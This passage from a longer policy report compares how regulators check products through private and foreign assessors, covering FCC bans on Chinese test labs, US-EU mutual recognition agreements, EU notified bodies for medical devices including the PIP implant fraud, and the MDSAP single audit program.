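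The rules took effect that September, and the FCC immediately began proceedings against seven laboratories that it said the Chinese government owned or controlled. In February 2026 it withdrew recognition from four in mainland China (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Withdraws Four Product Test Lab Approvals Citing Control by ‘Foreign Adversary’*, 2026). By the end of April it had refused or withdrawn recognition in 23 cases.

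In a later case of false results, SLG-CPC, a laboratory in Dongguan, admitted copying data from one test report into others, according to the FCC's *In Latest ‘Bad Labs’ Move, Chairman Carr Announces Enforcement Action* (2026). Thirty-three device registrations had apparently relied on identical reports, often for completely different products. The laboratory blamed inadequate review by its staff. The American system of certification before sale also failed, since private certifiers should have read those reports before approving the devices.

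On 29 October 2026 the FCC went beyond ownership and voted unanimously to stop recognizing laboratories and certification bodies in China and other countries that deny American laboratories reciprocal treatment. Evertiq's *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026) reports that the ban takes effect in December 2028. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, argued that laboratories see confidential designs months before a product's release and could steal them or let insecure equipment into the country.

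Neither the ownership rule nor the reciprocity rule measures how well a laboratory works. An accurate, privately owned laboratory in Shenzhen will lose recognition if China still doesn't accept American tests by the deadline. The concern about spying is reasonable, but the reciprocity rule would not address it if China opened its market to American laboratories. The ownership rule would still apply.

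The ban doesn't change the limits that a phone or doorbell must meet. Whether it improves checking depends on who replaces the laboratories that now do four fifths of the work. More than two years of notice should help, but laboratories elsewhere will need much more capacity, and rushing to add it could also lead to careless reports.

In an April 2026 order, the FCC created a faster review for devices tested in the United States or in economies with which it has a mutual recognition agreement. This has made the agreements more valuable.

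### What consumer groups feared

The consumer coalition TACD opposed most mutual recognition agreements in 2001. Its objection to treating different rules as equivalent doesn't apply to the telecom annex, which uses the importing side's rules. But TACD also warned that manufacturers would choose the most lenient laboratory, and that private or foreign assessors would not be accountable to the consumers they were supposed to protect. It expected governments to hesitate to improve rules that an agreement depended on. It also objected to letting closed committees make decisions affecting public safety, with trade officials in charge of the overall agreement.

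The fear that the agreement would freeze rules looks too pessimistic. Besides adopting the cybersecurity rules, Europe extended its law on recreational boats to cover noise and exhaust emissions. The agreement's boat annex covered only safety, and it has not operated since 2006. Europe thus chose the broader requirement over preserving the agreement on boats.

It is much harder to judge whether manufacturers looked for lenient laboratories. SLG-CPC shows that a careless laboratory can attract business, but it was in China, which had no agreement with the United States, so no Chinese authority had promised to audit it. TACD had asked governments to publish an assessment of each agreement after two years. Fifteen years later, Correia de Brito and colleagues found that governments rarely or never reported on how these agreements were used. The researchers concluded that the telecom annex works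 well, citing about 30 designated assessors and regular American requests to reassess them. Those facts are good evidence that the system operates, but they don't show whether devices tested abroad break the rules more often than those tested at home.

The economic benefits were smaller than supporters had hoped. Only two of the six annexes were in operation by 2016, covering about a fifth of the trade negotiators had expected to include. Even in telecom, differences in regulation still added an estimated 19 percent to the cost of American exports to Europe and 23 percent to that of European exports to America. The review suggests that repeated testing accounts for only a few percentage points of such costs, and most of the rest comes from having to meet different rules.

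One study in the review found that mutual recognition encouraged telecom companies to start exporting but did little for those that already exported. Large exporters often had long-standing arrangements with laboratories on both sides, so the agreement helped newcomers more. Regulators had to spend staff time on negotiations, audits and committees. In 2004 the European Commission decided not to pursue any more such agreements with the United States unless the two sides first aligned their rules.

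The small savings are partly reassuring for safety, though, because an agreement that removes only duplicate tests can't save companies much and also gives them little opportunity to avoid a requirement.

### Whether telecom was an easy case

A common explanation for the success in telecom is that the limits were measurable, the hazards were modest and the laboratories were comparable. Measurement clearly helped, because if two laboratories disagree about the doorbell's power, a third can test the same doorbell, and a regulator can buy one and check it years later. Most mistakes have limited consequences, such as a disturbed radio signal, and a recall can correct them. Laboratories on both sides could follow the same international guides.

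But the electrical safety annex had many of the same advantages and never came into operation. European and American laboratories had been testing for decades whether appliances overheat or give people shocks. The hazards are worse, since a faulty appliance can kill its owner, but the American workplace safety regulator, OSHA, mainly objected to how European governments had designated their assessors. It rejected applications because they were incomplete or not in English, and it insisted on inspecting laboratories itself, although the annex required it to rely on European inspections.

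Commercial interests differed too. Telecom companies wanted to launch products quickly in a global market, while Correia de Brito and colleagues cite evidence that American makers of electrical goods opposed the agreement because OSHA's certification shielded them from foreign competitors. The telecom annex was supposed to start only after a representative number of assessors had gained recognition under the electrical safety annex. It started anyway, which suggests the two sides cared enough about telecom to work around the condition.

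A 2004 agreement on marine equipment was easier still. It covered 49 product types, some of them critical in an emergency at sea, and each side accepted equipment that the other had approved under its own rules. Both had already based those rules on the standards of the International Maritime Organization. Countries can therefore accept each other's approvals even for products with serious hazards, if they have aligned their requirements first.

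The Chinese laboratories show that comparable technical ability may not be enough either. The FCC recognized them for years because they could measure radio signals accurately, and began withdrawing recognition when it started to consider who controlled them. Retesting a doorbell can reveal a false power reading, but not whether the laboratory passed the design to its government.

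## Medical devices: competing private assessors under one European rule

The consumer groups in TACD feared that manufacturers would look for the most lenient assessor. Medical devices are a harder test of that fear than telecom equipment, because a heart valve is harder to assess than a radio signal, and a faulty valve is hard to remove once implanted. European law has set common requirements for devices from bandages to pacemakers since the 1990s. For all but the simplest devices, a notified body must check compliance before sale, and the manufacturer chooses which one.

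### How competition can weaken a check

A company that develops a new heart valve can apply to a suitably qualified notified body in any EU member state, and pays that body for the assessment. If the body issues a certificate, the company can put the CE mark on the valve and sell it throughout the EU. The British government has also decided to accept the mark indefinitely, according to Healthcare Today's *Government confirms indefinite recognition of CE-marked medical devices* (2026).

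A certificate from a strict body and one from a lenient body give the same access to the market. The company gains little by choosing the strict body, which might ask for another clinical trial and delay the valve by years. The notified body knows that it would lose the fee and years of follow-up audits if the company went elsewhere. Patients would benefit from a stricter check, but they don't choose the assessor and usually cannot read its report. The member state that supervises the body also has a weak motive to intervene, since the body employs people there and most of the patients may live abroad.

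A company that can apply to another assessor after a rejection has a better chance of approval, even if no assessor is lenient. Suppose five bodies would each reject a particular unsafe valve 80 percent of the time. With a single assessor, the valve has a 20 percent chance of reaching patients. If the company can try all five in turn, and their verdicts are independent, the chance rises to 67 percent. The real figure would be lower because the bodies read the same file and are likely to notice the same faults. But a company that knows which body is the most lenient can go straight to it, and stricter standards at the other four would make no difference. AI developers would have the same opportunity if they could choose their own evaluators.

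Notified bodies also have reasons to be careful. One that certifies dangerous devices can lose its reputation or its designation, and patients may sue it. These deterrents work best when a failure appears quickly and people can trace it to the assessor, but an implant may take ten years to fail.

Nobody has good figures on how often manufacturers shop for a lenient assessor. The best-known evidence is a 2012 undercover investigation by the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph*. Reporters approached notified bodies with the file for an invented hip implant, similar in design to implants that manufacturers had recalled for shedding metal into patients. A Slovak body was willing to certify it. This proves that a company could find a lenient assessor, but it doesn't prove that many companies did. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical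 devices* (Damkjær, Elkjær and colleagues, 2025) cites an email in which a notified body refused to release clinical data and described itself as "working on behalf of the manufacturer".

### One agency instead of many assessors

In the United States, the company would have to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Manufacturers pay the FDA fees too, but they cannot take a rejected application to another agency.

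Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim (2012), in *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, reviewed 20 studies and reports on the two systems. They explain that the FDA exempts about two thirds of new devices, mostly low-risk ones, from formal review. Most moderate-risk devices go through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, usually without a clinical trial. The riskiest devices, such as the new heart valve, are supposed to go through premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence that they are safe and effective. A European notified body could approve the same valve on more limited tests if it worked as intended and its benefits outweighed its risks.

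The two systems therefore differed both in what they required and in who checked compliance, so a worse record in Europe could result from the lower requirement, the competing assessors or both.

European approval was much faster for high-risk devices. In one industry-linked report in the review, 46 devices that needed premarket approval reached the European market about three years before the American one, while devices on the 510(k) route arrived only about four months earlier. Another study found 23 high-risk devices that both systems had approved, all of them in Europe first. In one survey, 85 percent of companies called the European process predictable, compared with 22 percent for the FDA's.

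Faster approval helps patients if the device works. But in a sample of applications from 2002 to 2007, the FDA rejected seven high-risk devices for reasons such as flawed trials and missing data. Five of the seven had European approval.

The FDA itself often relied on weak evidence. It approved 78 heart and blood vessel devices based on 123 studies, only 27 percent of which assigned patients to treatments at random. Most of the studies' main outcomes were indirect measures, such as whether a surgeon had to reopen an artery, rather than whether patients lived longer.

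### What each side knew about the same devices

*Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* (Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister, 2014) compares the evidence for 27 heart and blood vessel devices approved in Europe with the evidence the FDA had when it made its own decisions. Notified bodies do not publish the clinical data they receive, so the paper instead uses ten of the evidence reviews that Austria's health ministry commissions before public hospitals adopt a new treatment.

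The table shows five of the devices. A case series reports on treated patients without comparing them with anyone else.

| Device | Evidence in the first Austrian review | Evidence for the US decision | US outcome by 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melody heart valve | Four case series of 8–68 patients | One case series of 99 | Approved for a rare condition |
| CoreValve heart valve | Ten case series of 8–86 patients | Randomized trial of 656 | Approved |
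| Symplicity, a blood pressure treatment | Case series of 50, randomized trial of 106 | Randomized trial of 535 | Trial failed, application suspended |
| Watchman heart implant | Four case series, a registry, randomized trial of 542 | Randomized trial of 707 | Denied |
| Zenith fenestrated aortic graft | Controlled study of 187, several case series | Controlled study of 42 | Approved |

The FDA usually had larger and better trials, though the Zenith graft is an exception. The comparison probably makes the European evidence look stronger than it was at approval, because companies applied to the Austrian system one to three years later and new studies could have appeared by then. Of the 27 devices, only seven had American approval by 2014, after a delay of three to seven years. The American process had stopped another four, at least temporarily, over doubts about their safety or effectiveness.

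The clearest case is Symplicity, a device that doctors threaded into the arteries of the kidneys to treat high blood pressure that drugs had not controlled. It received European approval in 2008 based on a small safety study. Six years later, a large American trial found that the device did not meet the trial's main goal. By then, European patients had undergone an invasive procedure of unproven benefit.

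A negative American decision did not always mean that the idea was bad. The FDA approved Watchman in 2015 after another trial, and a redesigned Symplicity in 2023. For devices like these, the American system delayed access until someone had worked out whether they were useful and for whom, while European hospitals used them before this was known.

### Devices that Europe approved first

Approving devices on little evidence should lead to more problems after they go on sale. Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, using 309 new heart, orthopedic and neurological devices approved in Europe between 2005 and 2010. They searched for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016.

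| First approval | Devices | With an alert or recall | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the EU | 232 | 62 | 27% |
| In the United States | 77 | 11 | 14% |

After the researchers adjusted for time, medical field, approval route and company size, the hazard of an alert or recall (its rate among devices that had not yet had one) was 2.9 times as high for devices approved first in Europe. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.4 to 6.2, because only 11 of the devices approved first in the US had an alert or recall. The true increase could therefore be modest or very large.

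Some of the gap may come from the sample, which includes only devices with European approval. A device that came out first in the United States and failed there before reaching Europe would be missing from the study. The 77 US-first devices had therefore survived a period of use in American hospitals that most of the others had not faced. The EU-first group, by contrast, includes 103 devices that the FDA had not approved by the end of the study, either because it had rejected them or for other reasons.

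The market that gets a device first will tend to discover its faults, even if both markets check equally well. But companies went to Europe first partly because its assessors asked for less, so a statistical model that removed the effect of early entry would also remove some of the effect of weak checking. Novelty is a more serious alternative explanation than early entry. If companies took their most experimental devices to Europe and their more familiar ones to the FDA, the European group would have had more problems under any system, and controlling for medical field and company size would not fully correct for this.

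Differences in reporting could bias the result in either direction. *Europe Has A Chance To Force Medical Device Companies*, by the international journalists' network ICIJ, explains that the FDA published the reports it received of malfunctions, injuries and deaths, more than 870,000 in a single year. European countries kept theirs in separate, confidential national systems and relied mostly on manufacturers to report. Problems with a device sold only in Europe were therefore easier to miss, so the true gap may be larger than the study found. But European authorities may have issued alerts for milder problems, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

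Kramer and colleagues, however, cite an estimate of about 105 high-risk recalls in the EU between 2005 and 2009, close to the American number even though the EU had approved more devices. If that estimate is right, Europe had fewer recalls per device. This may be because its devices were safer on average or because its authorities found fewer of the dangerous ones.

### Why recalls don't simply measure strictness

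A comparison within the United States shows how misleading recalls can be. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) followed 28,556 devices that the FDA had let onto the market between 2008 and 2017. The hazard of recall was 2.74 times as high for devices that had passed the stricter premarket approval as for those from the lighter 510(k) route, and 7.3 times as high for the most serious class of recall. They had expected more recalls among the 510(k) devices. Nine years after reaching the market, about 32 percent of the devices from the stricter route had been recalled, compared with 13 percent of the others.

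The stricter route did not make those devices dangerous. The FDA reserves it for devices such as pacemakers, which can kill a patient when they fail, and more often requires follow-up studies of them that reveal faults. Recalls therefore depend on how risky the devices were to begin with, how many defects the assessors missed, and how hard anyone looked afterward, as with toy alerts.

Suppose two countries each approve 1,000 devices. The strict country approves 50 with a serious defect and later finds and recalls 45 of them (90 percent). The lax country approves 100 such devices and finds and recalls 30 (30 percent). That leaves 70 defective devices in use in the lax country and five in the strict one, even though the lax country looks safer by number of recalls.

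Dubin and colleagues do not refute the European finding, because they compared pacemakers with wheelchairs, while Hwang and colleagues compared devices of broadly similar kinds. Together with the Austrian evidence, the higher alert rate makes it likely that Europe's lighter checks exposed patients to more defective devices. Neither study can show how much of this was due to competition among assessors. The best test would compare recall rates between notified bodies, since they all apply the same law, but the bodies' data are mostly secret. Damkjær and colleagues found 139 studies on medical device regulation and use, of which only nine looked at approval in the EU.

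### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company whose breast implants carried a genuine CE mark. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, audited PIP's quality system from 1997 and later reviewed the design file for the implants. The file described an approved medical silicone, but PIP filled many of the implants with a cheaper, industrial-grade silicone.

TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and employees hid the unapproved material and its paperwork before the auditors arrived. The auditors checked whether PIP had suitable procedures and whether its documents matched those procedures, but they did not test the gel in finished implants. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, roughly 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

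FDA inspectors had already visited PIP's factory in 2000 and criticized how it made a different, saline-filled implant. According to ICIJ, British regulators had worried for years that PIP drew "inappropriate conclusions" about implants that surgeons had removed, blaming their failure on other causes. European regulators usually asked manufacturers to investigate their own devices, so PIP was able to explain away evidence of its own fraud.

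A French court sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison for fraud. The company was insolvent, so many women sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland. One German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued that TÜV Rheinland would have discovered the deception if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that the directive then in force gave notified bodies no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read a manufacturer's business records. They had to take all necessary steps only if there was evidence that a device might not comply. The court held that national law governs when a notified body must compensate patients.

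German and French courts then differed on an assessor's liability for a poor check, although the product rules were the same in both countries. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in 2017, though it held in another PIP case in 2020 that patients could in principle sue a notified body. In France, the Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

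The PIP case is weaker evidence against competing assessors than critics sometimes suggest. Nobody has shown that PIP chose TÜV Rheinland for being lenient, and a public agency that announced its visits could have missed the same fraud. But competition helps explain why notified bodies rarely did more than the law required. A body that made unannounced visits and tested implants would have charged more and annoyed its clients, who could have gone to a rival for an equally valid certificate. If the law requires every body to make such visits, careful bodies no longer lose business by making them.

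### What the 2017 regulation changed

The scandal strengthened calls to take high-risk devices away from notified bodies. The European Parliament's health committee considered central approval in 2013, but its members "appeared split", according to Citeline's *EU Parliament's Public Health Committee Debates Device Reform Proposal*. The 2017 Medical Devices Regulation kept the notified bodies and tightened the rules for them.

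Every existing notified body had to apply for designation again. A national authority now assesses each applicant together with experts from the Commission and other member states, so a government can no longer approve a weak body on its own. Notified bodies must make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer of higher-risk devices at least once every five years and test samples. For the riskiest implants, an independent panel can comment on the notified body's review of the clinical evidence.

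The regulation also makes it harder for a manufacturer to try one notified body after another. When it applies to a new body, it must disclose any application that it withdrew before a decision or that another body refused. In the five-assessor example, the second assessor would know what the first had concluded, but the manufacturer could still choose the most lenient body at the outset.

Requirements for the devices rose as well. The riskiest need clinical data and a public summary of their safety and performance, and devices already on sale must meet the new rules. But how much evidence is enough is still open to interpretation. Damkjær and colleagues quote a consultant who told researchers that "there's no agreement on what clinical evidence is" under the regulation. Without that agreement, two competent bodies can apply the same rule and reach different verdicts.

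### Too few assessors and later deadlines

Europe had 75 notified bodies for medical devices in 2014, according to Wild and colleagues. When the new regulation took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic, only about 20 had qualified under it. These bodies had to assess new devices and reassess thousands of old ones, and each assessment took more work than before.

In January 2023, the Commission reported that more than 21,000 old certificates were due to expire between the start of that year and May 2024. It also reported that, by October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new rules and issued 1,990 certificates. Without more time, manufacturers would have had to withdraw many devices that doctors used every day.

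Citeline's *European Parliament Calls For Risk-Related Extensions Under MDR And IVDR* reports that Parliament's health committee had concluded that a delay was "inevitable" and wanted it to depend on how risky a device was. In 2023 the EU moved the May 2024 deadline for most old devices to the end of 2027 for the riskiest and the end of 2028 for the others. Manufacturers qualified only if they had applied for a new certificate in time, had not significantly changed the device and knew of no unacceptable risk.

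A patient could therefore receive an implant in 2027 that a notified body assessed only under the directives of the 1990s. This isn't necessarily dangerous, since doctors know a good deal about a device they have used for fifteen years. But the stricter law will not fully apply to much of the market until a decade after its adoption.

Some manufacturers withdrew devices instead of waiting. In June 2026, the Council of the European Union acknowledged in *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report on reforming the law, that shortages and the withdrawal of critical devices had followed the new rules. MedTech Europe, which represents the device industry, also complained of bottlenecks and unsustainable pressure on smaller companies in its statement *Revision proposal is first step towards fixing Europe's complex Medical Devices* (2025).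 The industry has an interest in lighter rules, but the problem is real. A company may drop a device for a rare childhood condition because recertifying it costs more than the sales bring in, in which case the stricter check harms the children who needed it.

The shortage also gave notified bodies more power over their clients. A manufacturer that has waited a year for an assessment is unlikely to start again with another body when the assessor asks for more data. So the EU reduced shopping among assessors partly by accident, with long queues as the drawback.

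### The simplification proposal of December 2025

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed to lighten the regulation. The proposal would put some devices in lower risk classes and remove the requirement to renew certificates every five years, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. Notified bodies would have to meet deadlines for their assessments, and the European Medicines Agency would coordinate national authorities and monitor shortages, according to EPR's *European Commission proposes a Regulation to simplify rules*. Manufacturers could also rely on a wider range of evidence.

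The association of German testing companies, TÜV-Verband, objects in *Medizinprodukte* that the proposal would largely abolish unannounced audits, and calls this a danger to patients. Its members, including TÜV Rheinland, earn money from audits, but the objection still deserves an answer because announced visits let PIP hide its silicone.

Other parts of the proposal would make checking more consistent. Joint teams of national and Commission experts would help monitor notified bodies after designation, which should make it harder for one to become the lenient option. The Commission could also set the level and structure of their fees. Fixed fees would limit competition on price, but a body could still attract clients by asking for less evidence. According to the Council's report, several governments worry that lower fees for small manufacturers would leave some notified bodies short of money.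 Those bodies would then have even more reason to keep their clients happy.

Governments broadly support the reform, but several are cautious about the combined effect of so many simplifications. No formal impact assessment has estimated that effect. The Commission considered one unnecessary because the law's main features would stay the same, and instead evaluated the existing rules and analyzed cost savings. Parliament had earlier called for a revision only after a thorough impact assessment, according to *S&Ds: Medical device safety is non-negotiable*, a statement from its center-left S&D Group. The evaluation may show that the present rules are too costly, but it does not show how many more defective devices would reach patients under lighter ones.

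Parliament's health committee adopted its position in early December 2026. It largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. TÜV-Verband responded that patients would still get fewer independent checks. The full Parliament aims to vote in early 2027 and must then agree on a final text with the member states, so the 2017 rules and their extended deadlines remain in force for now.

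## Medical inspections: regulators relying on each other's audits

A regulator that distrusts private assessors can send its own inspectors if it has enough of them, but the FDA did not have enough. US law required it to inspect domestic makers of moderate- and high-risk devices every two years. *Medical Devices*, a 2009 testimony from the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported the FDA's own estimates that it inspected domestic factories every three to five years and foreign factories making moderate-risk devices about once in 27 years. Other countries required inspections of many of the same factories.

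Since the 1990s, the FDA has tried to use other regulators' inspections in place of some of its own. An agreement with the EU on medical device factories failed, and one on drug factories succeeded after nearly twenty years. A program the FDA runs with four other regulators now covers more than 7,000 device factories.

### The device annex of 1998

The 1998 US-EU agreement, which worked well for telecom equipment, also had an annex on medical devices. European assessors would audit European factories against American rules, and American assessors would audit American factories against European rules. For some low- and moderate-risk devices, the assessors could also do the first review of the product itself.

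The FDA gave up little authority. The FDA's *Mutual Recognition of Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practice Inspection Reports* (1998), the rule that put the annex into American law, says only that the importing authority "may normally endorse" such reports. The FDA still decided whether a device could go on sale, and the talks could not conclude until the EU accepted this. The agency also signed a memorandum with the US trade office under which the FDA would cast the American vote on any matter within its authority.

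The annex took effect in December 1998 with a three-year transition, during which officials would train the other side's assessors and join them on audits. The FDA received no extra money for this. TACD (2001) cited an estimate that implementing just one part of the agreement would cost the American side more than $10 million.

By December 2001 neither the US nor the EU was ready to list any assessors, so they extended the transition by 24 months. *The US/EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2002), a joint progress report by the FDA and the European Commission, describes the following year. The FDA confirmed that one British and one German assessor met its criteria. It conducted six joint audits with European assessors, and the British assessor carried out two inspections alone. In November 2002 the FDA was still asking the American assessors about their legal status and their staff's qualifications.

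The annex then seems to have lapsed without being formally ended. USTR's *1998 U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Joint Committee Decisions* lists 30 decisions, most of which add assessors for telecom equipment or electromagnetic compatibility, but none adds one for medical devices. Yet the annex was still in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Mutual Recognition of Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practice Reports* (2020). According to RAPS, the European Commission complained during later trade talks that the two systems "remain divergent, resulting in double controls".

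One difficulty was that the FDA had to treat private European companies as equivalent to its own staff. TACD quotes a 1996 GAO finding that the conflict-of-interest rules for FDA reviewers were "more comprehensive" than those for European assessors. GAO also thought Europe's system was too unfinished for a meaningful comparison. A telecom laboratory could show its competence by measuring a signal correctly, but an auditor has to judge whether a factory's procedures are good enough, and the FDA could check that judgment only by accompanying the auditor.

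### Paying for an inspection that might never come

Manufacturers also had little reason to take part in such schemes, as the FDA found with a domestic one. A 2002 law required the FDA to accredit outside organizations to inspect device factories at the manufacturer's expense. The FDA accredited 17 of 23 applicants, according to GAO's *Medical Devices* (2007), but these organizations carried out only two independent inspections between March 2004 and October 2006.

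Training was one bottleneck, because each outside inspector had to complete three joint inspections with the FDA at factories that manufacturers volunteered. Weak incentives were a bigger problem, because the FDA inspected rarely and for free, while a company that hired an outside inspector paid to have its problems found sooner. In 2006 the FDA and Canada began a pilot in which one inspection would satisfy both countries. It had produced two inspections by May 2008, according to GAO's *Medical Devices* testimony that month.

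Companies want an outside inspection mainly when it replaces others they can't avoid. GAO's 2007 report counted one domestic inspection, which was designed to meet American, European and Canadian requirements in a single visit.

### Drug factories

The annex on drug manufacturing relied on public inspectorates instead of private assessors. French officials would inspect a factory in France against French requirements, and the FDA would normally accept their report once it had found the French system equivalent to its own. The FDA would therefore be accepting somewhat different rules as well as French inspectors. TACD objected that the American manufacturing rules covered a drug's safety, strength and purity, while the European definition mentioned only quality. It also considered the equivalence test too loose, because a regulator had to show only that it could remove bad products from the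 market, not that it had done so.

This annex stalled too. The FDA had to assess each national inspectorate separately, and ten more countries joined the EU in 2004. Progress picked up again after a 2012 American law expressly allowed the FDA to recognize foreign drug inspections. From 2014 FDA officials observed European inspectorates auditing one another, and the Europeans assessed the FDA. Each side judged whether the other's inspectorates were competent, which is quicker than repeating their inspections.

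The revival was part of talks on a wider transatlantic trade deal. When those talks stopped after Donald Trump's election, the inspection agreement went ahead without them, as an EU spokesman had predicted in Brennan's *TTIP on Thin Ice Not Likely to Delay US-EU Mutual GMP Recognition* (2017). The two sides amended the annex through *Decision No 1/2017 of 1 March 2017 of the Joint Committee* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2017).

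The new version allowed recognition to begin before every country was ready. The FDA recognized eight inspectorates by the deadline of 1 November 2017, including those of France, Italy and the United Kingdom. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Recognizes Eight EU Authorities, Triggers Mutual Recognition Provisions* reported that FDA inspections in those countries would now be the exception. By July 2019 the FDA had recognized inspectorates in all 28 EU member states.

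It is harder to say how many inspections this has saved. Lutter and Zorn studied the FDA's cooperation with the EU and found that the agency publishes plenty about which agreements it has signed but nothing useful about how far it has carried them out. The effect on safety depends on where the freed inspectors go. In 1998 the FDA said it would send some of them to countries and products with higher risks, which could protect patients better than a second visit to a well-run factory in France.

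### Where device regulators write common guidance

Meanwhile, device regulators were working directly on their requirements. The Global Harmonization Task Force, founded in 1992, brought together regulators and manufacturers from the United States, the EU, Canada, Japan and Australia to write guidance on device rules. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum replaced it in the early 2010s. Regulators run the forum, and industry advises it but is not a member.

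The forum can't make law, so each regulator chooses which documents to apply. The FDA's *CDRH International Harmonization Annual Assessment Fiscal Year 2025* reports that the agency has implemented 22 of the forum's 34 technical documents in full and 12 in part.

A critic of the 1998 agreement predicted that harmonization would lead to the lowest acceptable standards. The FDA replied that in its experience in the task force, when one regulator had a requirement that others lacked, explaining the reason often persuaded the others to adopt it. This is plausible for experts who share a goal and have no investment to lose, though the FDA was describing its own work.

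The forum also maintains codes for reporting device problems, so that a given malfunction has the same code everywhere. This makes individual reports easier to understand, but national totals still aren't comparable because countries define reportable events differently and set reporting deadlines ranging from two to 30 days.

### One audit for five regulators

The Medical Device Single Audit Program grew out of the forum's work. Its members are the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. It became fully operational in January 2017, according to FDA's *Third-Party Inspection (Devices)*.

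Suppose a German company sells infusion pumps in all five countries. It hires one of the program's auditing organizations, most of which are private companies. The auditor checks the factory against ISO 13485, an international standard for managing quality in device manufacturing, and then against each country's additional requirements. The first audit covers the whole quality system. The auditor does shorter audits in the next two years and another full audit in the third year.

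The auditor grades each fault from 1 to 5, using a scale that the task force published in 2012, and sends the report to the regulators. If the company has fixed or is fixing its faults, the auditor can issue a certificate. Some terms are easier than the FDA's own. For example, the company has a month to respond fully to the most serious faults, compared with 15 working days after an FDA inspection, according to FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2022).

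The manufacturer chooses and pays the auditor, as it does with a European notified body, so it could look for a lenient one. The program limits this by setting the length of each audit with a common formula, which stops auditors from competing by offering shorter visits. It also requires all auditors to follow the same sequence of tasks and use the same report form.

The regulators jointly supervise the auditing organizations over a four-year cycle. Before recognizing an organization, they review its documents, visit its offices and watch it conduct three audits. They don't help or intervene during these audits, because they are assessing the auditor rather than the factory. After recognition, they visit the organization every year and watch further audits.

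The regulators can watch only a small share of the audits, however. *Using MDSAP in reliance* (Ishibashi 2026), a presentation by a scientist at Japan's device regulator, counts 31,426 audits between January 2018 and May 2025, or about 350 a month. Fifteen organizations conducted them in 82 countries, and 7,357 factories and other sites were taking part. An auditor may also be more careful when officials from five governments are watching. Routine visits are announced, as PIP's were, though the program also allows unannounced ones.

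This program grew, unlike the earlier ones, largely because Canada made the certificate compulsory for licensing all but the lowest-risk devices. Companies that wanted to sell those devices there had to pay for the audit anyway, so letting the other four regulators use the report cost the companies little. The number of sites rose from 229 to 7,357 over 34 quarters, and grew fastest around the time Canada was replacing its previous scheme.

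### Sharing evidence and sharing the decision

The five regulators receive the same report about the infusion pump factory but do different things with it. The table follows the FDA document.

| Regulator | What the audit can do | What the regulator keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Serve as evidence that the manufacturer complies | Its own assessment of that evidence |
| Brazil | Replace its factory inspection for higher-risk devices | A new inspection if the company failed the last one |
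| Canada | Meet a compulsory condition for a license | The decision on the license |
| Japan | Replace a site visit or much of the paperwork | Inspections of certain sites, such as those using human or animal tissue, and of others when needed |
| United States | Replace routine inspections | Inspections after complaints or violations, and those tied to approving the riskiest devices |

A regulator outside the core group can set its own threshold too. South Korea waives its site visit if the audit report is good enough, but inspects the factory itself if the auditor found one grade 5 fault or at least two grade 4 faults. In 2025 it received 54 of the program's reports or certificates and waived the first site visit in 40 cases, according to Kim, a Korean official who spoke at the same workshop as Ishibashi.

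The regulators share only the evidence, so each country can set its own threshold, as it can under the telecom annex. If they had agreed to share the decision too, they would have needed a single threshold, and Korea might have had to accept factories that it now inspects. The drawback is that a company can pass the audit and still face questions from five authorities.

*Harmonizing health* (Dangy-Caye, Mousset and colleagues, 2025) describes how medicine regulators use each other's work to different degrees. In a full review, a regulator assesses the whole file. In an abridged review, it relies on a trusted authority's assessment and focuses on local requirements. In a verification review, it confirms that the product meets set criteria based on an earlier approval elsewhere. The local regulator signs the approval in each case, but after a verification review it may know little about the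 product beyond what the foreign authority told it.

*Q4 2025 Continues with Commitments to Market Data Transparency, Regulatory Reliance* (Loh, 2026) reports that Malaysia offers verification for eligible devices approved by authorities on its list, and that it recently added Singapore's and Thailand's authorities to that list. Without this kind of reliance, a regulator with few specialists may have a long queue or review devices only superficially. But if a country isn't in a position to disagree with the foreign authority, that authority is in effect making the decision.

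Canada's rule also gives private auditors part of the licensing decision. They can keep a device out of Canada, because a company can't get a license without a certificate, but a good audit doesn't guarantee a license.

The EU observes the program but doesn't use its reports in place of its own checks. MedTech Europe's *Call to manufacturers* (2026) reported in July that European officials were still comparing the program's requirements with EU law, and asked companies to let those officials watch combined audits. Britain and South Korea had expressed interest in full membership.

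### What the FDA kept when it adopted ISO 13485

Until 2026, the program's auditors had to check the FDA's quality rules for device makers separately from the international standard, ISO 13485, though the two overlapped heavily. On 2 February 2026, the FDA replaced most of its rules with ISO 13485, making the standard legally binding.

The FDA kept American legal definitions where the standard conflicts with them, and added requirements for labeling, packaging, and records of complaints and repairs. Its separate rules on reporting injuries, recalling devices and giving them identification codes still apply. It adopted only the 2016 edition, so a future edition that weakened a requirement wouldn't change American law unless the FDA adopted it too.

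The change gave inspectors more power in one respect. The old rule generally kept them from reading a company's internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, so that companies would be candid in them. The new rule lets inspectors read these records and see whether managers knew about a fault, though companies may respond by writing less down.

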